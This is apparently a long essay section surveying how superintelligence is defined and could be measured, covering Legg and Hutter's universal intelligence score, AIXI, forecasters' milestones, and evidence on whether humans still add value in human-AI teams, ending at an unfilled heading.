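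The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take almost the opposite view of tools in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they reject treating it as a separate species. They argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" is incoherent once one separates a system's capability from its power. If they are right, it makes little sense to compare a machine with people without their tools, because the people who actually deal with the machine will have AI of their own.

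For many practical purposes, a machine should be compared with people who have AI tools. A bank worried about an AI thief should ask how the thief would do against guards who use AI, since those are the guards it will employ. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that anyone deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. They leave open whether people in a benchmark should have AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task.

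But the comparison doesn't work as a definition of superintelligence. People who can use the machine will usually do at least as well as it does, if only by letting it do the job, so neither a weak chatbot nor a system that cured every disease in a week would count as superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept this, because they doubt that superintelligence is a coherent concept. Their argument bears on whether people can stay in charge of capable machines. A comparison tied to a fixed date is better for finding out whether machines have become more capable, and someone who wants to know both will need both comparisons.

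### A score without a comparison group

The DeepMind report takes inspiration from a mathematical score defined without reference to people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote the report, set out the score nearly twenty years earlier in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they had surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

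An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads the toss will give and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think seemingly any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

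An agent's score adds up its results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

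Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best one to try. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but we would not think somebody clever for choosing it. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that choose the simpler pattern, as most people do.

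Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the agent has two buttons, and the same one always gives a reward. In the second, it has to alternate between the buttons to get the reward. The third is chess. A chess machine plays chess perfectly but presses the buttons at random. A simple learner soon works out both button games but always loses at chess. The complexities below are invented, and a real description of chess would be far longer than ten bits.

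| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess machine's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternate the buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.188** | **0.325** |

The learner scores much higher, because perfect chess is worth less than 0.001. With equal weights, the chess machine would have had the higher average, 0.67 against 0.57. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

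Nobody can compute the true score. To establish an environment's complexity, one has to prove that a program is the shortest one that describes it, which means knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. One can therefore find a short program but cannot, in general, be sure that it is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* develops an estimate because the original is "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly".

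A worse problem, which more computing power would not solve, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If a language had chess built in, so that describing chess took one bit and each of the button games took one bit more than before, the chess machine would score 0.594 and the learner 0.163. Their order would be reversed, although neither had changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that a suitable choice of language can bring any agent that a computer can run arbitrarily close to the maximum score. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". A sensible person would not choose their contrived languages, but nobody has found one that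 is uniquely natural, so the problem of which tasks to include remains as a less visible choice of language.

The score also gives no figure for people. Legg and Hutter thought humans would do well in very simple environments but found it hard to say how they would do in complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might already beat us. Without a human score, we can't mark the point on the scale that is "well above human". Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, but take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum with no natural threshold for AGI or superintelligence. This is probably the most anyone can take from it at present.

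### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates the probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It explores when exploring is likely to increase later reward and stops when it has learned enough. Because the score is a weighted average across environments, other agents can still do better than AIXI in some of them.

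No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that nobody can compute the score, so no machine could meet a definition that required it to equal AIXI. AIXI is still useful as an upper limit, because it shows that even a perfect reasoner has to learn from limited evidence, which bounds how quickly any superintelligence could find things out. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a way of learning, so the fair comparison is with the whole process that trains a language model, not with the finished model.

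However, AIXI is only as good as its starting assumptions. Leike and Hutter constructed a version that assigns a high probability to never receiving reward again if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine gives tolerable reward, this AIXI never tries anything else, even though it is an ideal reasoner, and so never learns that the threat is false. A practical definition has to be based on how well a machine does in this world, where its assumptions may be good or bad.

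### Forecasters' milestones

People who forecast AI need events they can put a date on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several of their targets, such as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. These definitions of AGI stop at roughly the human level. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, goes further. Most of its milestones concern AI research, because Kokotajlo's team expected progress there to speed up everything else.

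| Milestone in *AI 2027* | What the machine can do | Estimated speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer, but faster and in many copies | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human researcher's | 250 times |
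| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task much better than the best person | 2,000 times |

The last column compares the pace of progress in AI methods with the pace the same company would manage without AI's help. Its figures are forecasts of each machine's effect, not conditions the machine must meet. The superhuman coder does have numerical conditions. Using 5 per cent of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Together, the agents would produce as much as 900 of the best engineers for every engineer on the staff.

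A superhuman coder could be useless at law or medicine, so only the last milestone is a definition of superintelligence. It compares the machine with individuals, as Morris and colleagues do, but asks for a large margin. The group's forecasting model of December 2025 made "much better" more precise: the gap between a superintelligence and the best people has to be twice the gap between the best people and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median chess professional had a rating of 2,500 and the world champion 2,850, the gap would be 350 points, so a machine would have to be 700 points above the champion, at 3,550.

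This is a neat way to define "far better", since it takes its unit from the differences among people. It works well in chess, which has a rating system. One could count errors in diagnosis, but if the best doctors already make very few, there may be no room for a gap twice as large. Novels and diplomacy have no agreed scale, so "twice the gap" is hardly more precise there than "far better".

### Whether one level can describe an uneven machine

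All these definitions except the mathematical ones assign a machine a level of ability, and many writers doubt that a machine with uneven abilities has such a level. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, people differ too much at any given kind of thinking for there to be a single human level, and a machine would also be far above people in some respects and well below them in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that any way of reducing it to one number will be arbitrary.

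*A Definition of AGI* (2025) shows how an overall score can hide weaknesses. It divided general intelligence into a set of cognitive abilities and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) an overall score of 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57 per cent. The models were strong in some abilities and very weak in others, notably long-term memory, and they sometimes used a strength to compensate for a weakness. For example, a model with a poor memory can seem to remember a conversation by rereading a long record of it. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they create a brittle illusion of generality.

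Average scores are a bad way to judge whether a machine is superintelligent. Suppose the best expert in each field scores 100. A machine that scores 200 in nine fields and 20 in the tenth averages 182, and one that scores 150 in all ten averages 150. The first has the higher average, but only the second beats the experts in every field. This is a reason to count the fields in which a machine meets the standard instead of averaging its scores, and most of the definitions already do so. Morris and colleagues require a minimum performance over most tasks, and Genewein and colleagues require superiority in virtually all domains. Neither definition limits how much a machine's performance can vary above the required level.

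Jaggedness makes the exact wording of a definition matter more. A machine that beats people in nine fields out of ten passes if the definition requires "most fields" and fails if it requires "all". The result also depends on how people divide up the fields. If someone splits the tenth field into five, the same machine wins in nine out of 14, and its score falls from 90 per cent to 64. Under the strict rule, the machine doesn't qualify until it beats people in its worst field. By then it may have been far beyond them in the other nine for years, with whatever benefits and dangers that brings. Anyone who uses "superintelligence" as a warning should therefore not wait until a machine wins in every field.

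*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look easy, and argues that such errors do not by themselves refute outstanding general intelligence. That seems right for occasional errors, but if a machine fails at the same kind of task every time, those failures should count against it.

Some writers would give up on general levels. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) observes that anything that computes has separate amounts of memory, processing speed, and input and output. 4gravitons sympathises with the view that researchers should study the particular capabilities they care about. This is good advice for researchers, but a government that has to decide when special rules apply needs some way of combining the capabilities, even if it is partly arbitrary.

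### Vallor's charge against "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the idea of scoring machines against people on tasks. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes a September 2023 conference where she questioned the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who had been warning that people might lose control of superhuman AI. She asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she added. In her view, talk of superhuman AI makes people forget the parts of being human that they care about most.

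Vallor mainly criticizes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. She argues that if we reduce intelligence to what a market will pay for, a machine only has to produce more and better output than a person to count as superhuman. Her criticism of that definition is fair, because it leaves out intelligent acts that nobody is paid for, such as a parent calming a frightened child.

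Vallor's objection is weaker against the other definitions. Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's charter on similar grounds, because economic value may leave out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They want a benchmark to include social skills and tasks that people value for any reason, including artistic and social ones. Bostrom's 1997 definition already required social skills and general wisdom. But under all of these definitions, only what the machine does counts. A machine that reliably calmed frightened children would get credit whether or not it felt anything, and Vallor would say that the most important part was missing.

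Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness because nobody agrees on how to detect it in a machine, but they don't deny that it matters. A system without consciousness could still design weapons or run a company better than any group of people, and those who had to deal with it would need a word for that ability. Vallor wants governments to control powerful and unreliable AI more effectively, and says only that one can argue for this without calling the systems superhuman. Writers could partly address her objection by always naming the activity, as in "superhuman at proving theorems" instead of "superhuman". The same care would help with "superintelligence", which in every definition here refers to how well a machine performs and leaves open whether it is more than human in any other way.

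## Testing whether people still add anything to the machine

Whether a definition of superintelligence includes people matters only while people change the result. If a machine does just as well alone as it does with a thousand experts, including the experts in the definition doesn't change whether it counts as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues describe a "human obsolescence" definition built on this idea, in which a system is superintelligent if its general intelligence score is virtually the same whether it works alone or with a large group of people.

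The definition can be tested today. An evaluator can compare a machine working alone with the same machine working with people, using a wide range of ordinary tasks rather than a general intelligence score. The DeepMind report instead adopts a comparison with the experts of 2010, which nobody can carry out.

Genewein and colleagues give two reasons for not testing for superintelligence by whether people can still improve a machine's work. First, the test sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, because a machine could far outdo the experts of 2010 and still do better with human help, especially if people use AI to keep improving what they contribute. Second, it could wrongly suggest that people are obsolete once they can add no thinking to a machine's work, when somebody would still have to use the machine to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile.

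Forecasters have good reason to avoid this definition, because its bar is so high that a machine could transform the world long before passing the test. The high bar is not a problem for a hospital deciding whether doctors should check the machine's diagnoses, because the test measures whether the checking improves them, which is what the hospital needs to know.

Sam Altman proposed something similar in December 2025, in the interview published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025). His candidate definition of superintelligence was a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI", according to the transcription in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Taken literally,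 this is almost impossible to satisfy, because a person assisted by the system could match it by letting it do the job. The DeepMind wording avoids this problem because it requires only a tie. Angelo (2026) reported Altman as saying in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would eventually run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". This is a much lower bar, because he did not mention executives who have AI to help them.

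### How to run the test

An evaluator needs three scores on the same tasks: one for people alone, one for the machine alone and one for the two together. The deadline has to be the same for all three, and its length affects the result, because a person can add little in ten seconds but perhaps a good deal in a month. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two quantities from these scores. *Augmentation* is the team's score minus the score of people alone. *Synergy* is the team's score minus the better of the two separate scores.

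| People alone | Machine alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 84 | 84 − 60 = 24 | 84 − 90 = −6 |
| 75 | 70 | 82 | 82 − 75 = 7 | 82 − 75 = 7 |

In the top row, people score 24 points higher with the machine than without it, but the team scores 6 points lower than the machine alone. A study that never scored the machine alone would report the gain and miss the loss. In the bottom row, the team outscores people alone and beats the machine alone by 12 points, so this machine is far from passing the obsolescence test.

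A team that includes the machine can always submit the machine's answers unchanged. The team in the top row could have scored 90 that way, so its 84 is a sign of bad coordination. It doesn't show that the people had nothing to offer. On a test of 100 questions, they might have corrected four of the machine's ten mistakes but wrongly overruled ten of its correct answers, giving 90 + 4 − 10 = 84. If they had intervened only on the four mistakes, the team would have scored 94.

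Bad coordination can also let a machine pass when it should fail. If people correct six mistakes and introduce six new ones, the team scores 90, the same as the machine alone, even though the people knew enough to raise the score to 96. An evaluator should therefore try several ways of organising the team and retest the best one on fresh questions, in case it won by luck. One team that reliably beats the machine shows that people still add something, but if every team fails, it may only mean that nobody has found the right way to work with the machine.

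Establishing a tie also takes many questions. In the example with six corrections and six new errors, the team and the machine get different results on 12 questions in 100. On a 100-question test, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their scores is almost 7 points either way. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 4,600 questions. The questions would also have to be hard, because people can add at most 2 points to a machine that already scores 98.

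### Chess

Chess players ran an informal version of this test for about two decades. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method, because they were good at getting several programs to examine a position and at deciding which to believe. Such teams became known as centaurs, and people still cite them as proof that a person with a machine beats a machine alone.

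As the programs improved, the human share of the work shrank. In correspondence chess, players may use programs and have days to choose a move, and nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. People may no longer add anything, or they may add a little understanding that doesn't produce wins because chess is probably a draw with perfect play.

A tie in one game would not make a chess program superintelligent, but the history of centaurs shows that results can go out of date. The amateurs' victory was good evidence about the programs of 2005, but it would be a mistake to apply it to later ones.

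### Experiments before 2024

The largest early body of evidence has the same limitation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, the last of whom also developed the idea of superminds, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around their average, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations is 5 points. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which is augmentation, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone, so there was no synergy.

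The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams gained 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly because it kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

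Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain how a good team can become a bad one when only the machine improves. The people would keep overruling it about as often as before, and more of their corrections would be wrong.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the machine in advance. The average therefore mostly reflects one way of organising a team and is weak evidence about others. Teams did better at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing from a fixed set of options, although the gain of 0.19 on creative tasks could have been chance. The researchers left out tasks that people or machines cannot do at all alone, where one might expect a team to be most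 useful.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, became the best-known example of a human-machine team doing worse than the machine alone. Late in 2023, the researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

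The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Subtracting the medians gives an augmentation of 2 points and a synergy of minus 16. The size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain because the researchers ran it on the cases only three times. Their margin of error puts its advantage over unassisted doctors anywhere from 2 to 30 points. Even so, the doctors gained little from having access to a model that scored higher than they did.

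Inexperience may be part of the reason. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used the chatbot once or never, while the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone. Another trial at the same three institutions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors open-ended questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without. More recently, according to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Brodeur and colleagues found that a newer reasoning model beat doctors on several tests of diagnosis and treatment, some of which used real emergency-department cases.

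### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI systems in the 106 experiments were classifiers and other tools that could not write a paragraph. It was reasonable to hope that people would work better with a machine they can talk to. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) tested this with a new meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the old one. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers.

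| | Earlier AI systems (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same, and the differences between the columns are too small to show that teams have become worse. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments because most researchers still do not score the machine alone. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20.

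The evidence on how to organise a team has changed. In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's suggestions to people made no measurable difference, and there were too few experiments on dividing up the work to draw a conclusion. In the newer one, people gained more when the AI explained itself, and teams that divided the work did better on both augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory. For example, researchers who divide up the work may also choose tasks that suit a team. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from the older data that where the AI is already better at a checkable decision, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless somebody deliberately designed the collaboration.

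AI agents did most of the work on the new meta-analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which is too few to rule out a significant number of errors. A larger problem for judging the machines of December 2026 is that the experiments mostly tested models that stronger ones have since replaced, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers and peer review takes months.

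*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely why teams gain so little. The researchers collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to questions that tested knowledge, careful reading of long texts and the ability to spot deception. They dropped one set of factual questions from the team experiments because the model already got 98.3 per cent of them right. On the rest, the model scored 68.9 per cent, and the majority answer of the people who saw each question was right 49.9 per cent of the time. When a program chose between the human and machine answers to each question according to how confident each side was, the combination scored 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points more than the model alone.

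A perfect referee would have raised the score further, to about 78 per cent, because people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions. The program could not find these questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is knowing when to ask a person. Judged only on overall scores, GPT-5-mini would have come close to passing the obsolescence test on this set of questions, even though people knew the answers to nearly a third of the ones it got wrong.

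The researchers also tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Showing them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model scored 37.7 per cent, a difference of about one question in a set of fewer than 200. People improved mostly by accepting correct suggestions and became only slightly better, if at all, at catching the model's mistakes. Splitting questions into parts and giving people the parts the model was unsure of helped with long texts and factual searches but did not help with spotting deception. Specialists might have added more than the participants, who were members of the public recruited online, though people might add less to a stronger model than GPT-5-mini.

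Whether people can add anything depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the machine. In the earlier example, people alone score 60 and the machine scores 90. If their errors are unrelated, people will be right on about six of the ten questions the machine gets wrong, and a team that always chose the right answer when either had it could score 96. If people are also wrong on all ten, choosing between the two answers can't raise the score above 90. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found this effect in two collections of pictures labelled by both people and machines. Teams gained 4.2 percentage points when human and machine errors were only weakly related. When the errors were more closely related, the gain was 0.3 points, which could have been chance. In the favourable cases, always accepting the machine's answer lowered the score by 3.9 points.

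Pictures are a favourable example because people and machines learn to see differently. In science, their errors may be more alike. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that researchers and AI systems often rely on the same papers, datasets and conventional assumptions, so a second opinion from either may add little. A scientist who learned a false assumption from a textbook is unlikely to correct a model that learned it from the same textbook.

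Medical trials are larger, but they rarely include the comparisons needed to calculate synergy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal system of two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. This is strong evidence of augmentation, but because the trial had no group in which the machine read the scans alone, we can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the machine.

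Sánchez also discusses a study of doctors who search the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. After AI assistance became routine, the share of patients in whom they found such growths when working without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If the effect is real, a machine could pass the obsolescence test after a few years without improving, because the people around it had lost practice. To guard against this, an evaluator should include people who have kept their skills, or record how well people do alone each year.

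### Groups of agents

If people contribute mainly by organising the work, other machines might be able to do that too. If many copies of a model count as one system, as they do in the DeepMind report, then a fair test compares a team of people and agents with the best group of agents, not with a single model. Ten agents with a human manager may get more done than one agent, but an eleventh agent might have managed them just as well.

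*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated a separate question, whether agents form capable groups without anybody organising them. The researchers studied Moltbook, the social network for AI programs, which had more than two million members at the time. They defined collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member working alone, which is the same comparison as synergy but among machines. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted problems and left the other agents to discuss them.

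The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. The discussions on Moltbook reached the right answer to 0.14 per cent, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. But the group also did badly on the 35 questions that did get a response. At least one comment contained the right answer for 11.4 per cent of these questions, but the discussion as a whole settled on it for only 8.6 per cent. The two models alone answered 14.3 and 20.0 per cent of the same questions correctly.

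Li and colleagues then tried easier tasks to find out where the cooperation failed. They posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among several comments. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply. When agents did try to solve a problem, they were right 11 times out of 12, so they could combine information from different members but seldom did. In the simplest task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and continue the count. Thirty-five of the 50 threads got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies in the other threads continued the count correctly.

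These results are good evidence against the idea that a large enough crowd of agents will become a superintelligence by itself. We can learn much less from them about agents that have assigned roles, a shared goal and a reason to answer each other, as agents in companies normally do. A human office would also do badly if nobody had to reply to messages. To measure what people add to machines, an evaluator would need to organise the groups of agents as carefully as the mixed teams they compete with.

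### Choosing the question and using the answer

Scoring begins after somebody has chosen the task, so it leaves out the work people do beforehand. In the trial with doctors, GPT-4 scored its 92 per cent without a doctor working alongside it, but clinicians had already examined the patients, ordered laboratory tests and summarised the findings. Goh and colleagues therefore warn that their result does not support letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor. Even if people cannot improve on a machine's reading of a summary, the machine may still depend on them to notice what belongs in it.

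Records of everyday use also hide the human contribution. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on the longest tasks that its models complete in real conversations. Users in those conversations choose tasks that suit the AI, correct its output, solve parts of the problem themselves and steer it over many turns. The figures therefore describe people and the machine together, though readers may take them as a measure of the machine alone.

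An evaluator could include some of this work in the test by setting a larger task. If the task were to find a proof from scratch, Alpöge's choice of leads in the Riemann proof would count. A larger coding task would likewise include the steering that engineers at Google DeepMind still give to code written by AI. The evaluator could even leave the choice of problem open. For example, a group of machines and a group of machines and researchers could each receive a year's funding to reduce deaths from heart disease, and each could decide what to study. If both groups saved the same number of lives, the researchers would have added nothing measurable, even to the choice of what to study.

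Somebody would still have decided to spend the money on heart disease and to measure success by fewer deaths. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Altman thinks human ability will keep its value, though not as "raw, intellectual horsepower". Part of what remains for people is deciding what they want, which is not an ability. Suppose the machines develop a drug that adds two months to a patient's life and causes constant nausea. Even if they can predict both effects better than any doctor, the patient still has to decide whether to take it.

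## Benchmarks, expert tasks and pass marks

The obsolescence test can show that people no longer improve a machine's results, but it does not measure how far the machine is ahead of them. For that, an evaluator has to give people and the machine the same tasks and decide in advance how large a lead counts as a pass. Researchers have published several tests that might be suitable, though passing most of them would show much less than superintelligence.

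### Beating teams of experts

Few definitions of superintelligence include an exact pass mark. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes one for the top level of a six-level scale. The scale's name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. Level 0 is office software that follows a fixed script, level 4 is AGI and level 5 is superintelligence.

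To place a machine on the scale, an evaluator gathers tasks and sorts them into families, such as browsing the web or building software, with at least five tasks in each. Every task gets a score from 0 to 1. Websites and software libraries change between attempts, so a machine can't pass by repeating a memorised routine. Teams of human experts do the same tasks with the same equipment and cost limits, and a superintelligence has to beat them in every family.

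Chojecki would also let the evaluator replace the experts with the best existing AI system. A definition of superintelligence should not allow this, because two equally good machines from rival companies would both fail the test even if each was far better than any team of experts.

Whether the machine has beaten the experts in a family depends on its *margin*, the average lead divided by the uncertainty in that lead:

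margin = average lead ÷ (spread ÷ √number of tasks)

The spread is the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. Chojecki suggests a pass mark of 2, which a machine no better than the experts would reach by luck about one time in 40. *Coverage* is the share of families in which the machine's margin reaches the pass mark.

Suppose the experts average 0.60 on legal tasks and the machine averages 0.64, with a spread of 0.20. The result depends on how many tasks the evaluator used. The bottom row shows a machine with a much smaller lead.

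| Tasks | Average lead | Uncertainty | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.20 ÷ 5 = 0.04 | 1 | Fail |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.20 ÷ 10 = 0.02 | 2 | Pass |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.20 ÷ 100 = 0.002 | 2 | Pass |

The machine in the top two rows is equally good in both, and passes the second time only because the evaluator set more tasks. The machine in the bottom row passes with 60.4 points out of 100 against the experts' 60. A margin of 2 is good evidence that a machine is better than the experts, but the difference could be tiny. Statistical significance is therefore not enough for a pass mark, because superintelligence is supposed to be *well* above the human level.

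An evaluator can fix the rule by subtracting a minimum lead from the average lead before dividing. If the minimum is 0.10, the machine in this example needs an average lead of 0.18 on 25 tasks, 0.14 on 100 tasks or 0.104 on 10,000. Adding tasks still lowers the lead a machine needs to pass, but never below 0.10.

A fixed minimum lead of 0.10 doesn't work where the experts already score 0.95, because the machine would need 1.05 and the maximum is 1. It would be better to require the machine to close a share of the gap between the experts' score and the maximum, say half. The machine would then need 0.80 where the experts score 0.60, and 0.975 where they score 0.95. Chojecki already measures the benefit of teamwork among agents as a share of the room left for improvement, so the scale could easily measure the lead over experts the same way.

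The number of families a machine must pass also matters. Chojecki's condition sets coverage at 95 per cent but also requires the margin in every family, which makes the required coverage 100 per cent. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the lower figure "as a reminder", but treats 95 per cent as enough in a later proof. With 20 families, the two readings differ by one family, and both are hard to meet with small samples. A machine whose true lead is three times the uncertainty in all 20 families would, by chance, have a measured lead of less than twice the uncertainty in about one family in six. It would therefore pass all 20 only about 3 per cent of the time, and at least 19 about 15 per cent of the time. With nearly three times as many tasks, it would pass all 20 about 97 per cent of the time.

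### Further conditions on self-improvement

Beating the experts is not enough for level 5. The machine must also meet these conditions:

- *Progress that does not slow down.* In at least 80 per cent of the families, each further unit of resources that the machine spends on improving itself must bring at least as much progress as the one before. In the rest, progress may slow only slightly.
- *New tools and methods.* The machine must keep finding new software tools and revising its own methods. The evaluator checks that each gain disappears when the change is switched off.
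- *A jump beyond AGI.* The machine's overall score must be two steps above the level-4 score. In Chojecki's illustration, each step divides the distance from a perfect score by about 2.7, so two steps from 0.85 lead to 0.98.
- *High marks on particular abilities.* It must score at least 0.9 for coordinating agents, for judging how likely things are, and for the amount of good work it does per dollar. A robot needs 0.9 for physical action as well.

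Chojecki's measure of progress accounts for the ceiling on scores. If a machine improves from 0.80 to 0.90, and then from 0.90 to 0.95 for the same spending, it has halved its distance from a perfect score of 1 each time, which can count as steady progress.

Under these conditions, a machine that outperformed every team of experts would not reach level 5 if its owner prevented it from changing itself. This is realistic. Thompson notes that Anthropic "deliberately limited" its Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 models in the skills that most directly speed up AI development. A company that did this thoroughly could keep a machine from reaching the top level without making it worse at law or medicine. Reporting the lead over experts and the rate of self-improvement as separate results would be clearer.

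Chojecki also proves that a level-3 machine, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 in a finite time under certain assumptions. One is that whenever the machine is below the pass mark in some family, its margin grows by at least a fixed amount for each unit of resources it spends. Such a margin must eventually reach the pass mark, so the result follows mostly from this assumption. The scale is a plan for a test, because Chojecki left the detailed tasks to later papers and tested no real system.

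### Compression instead of questions

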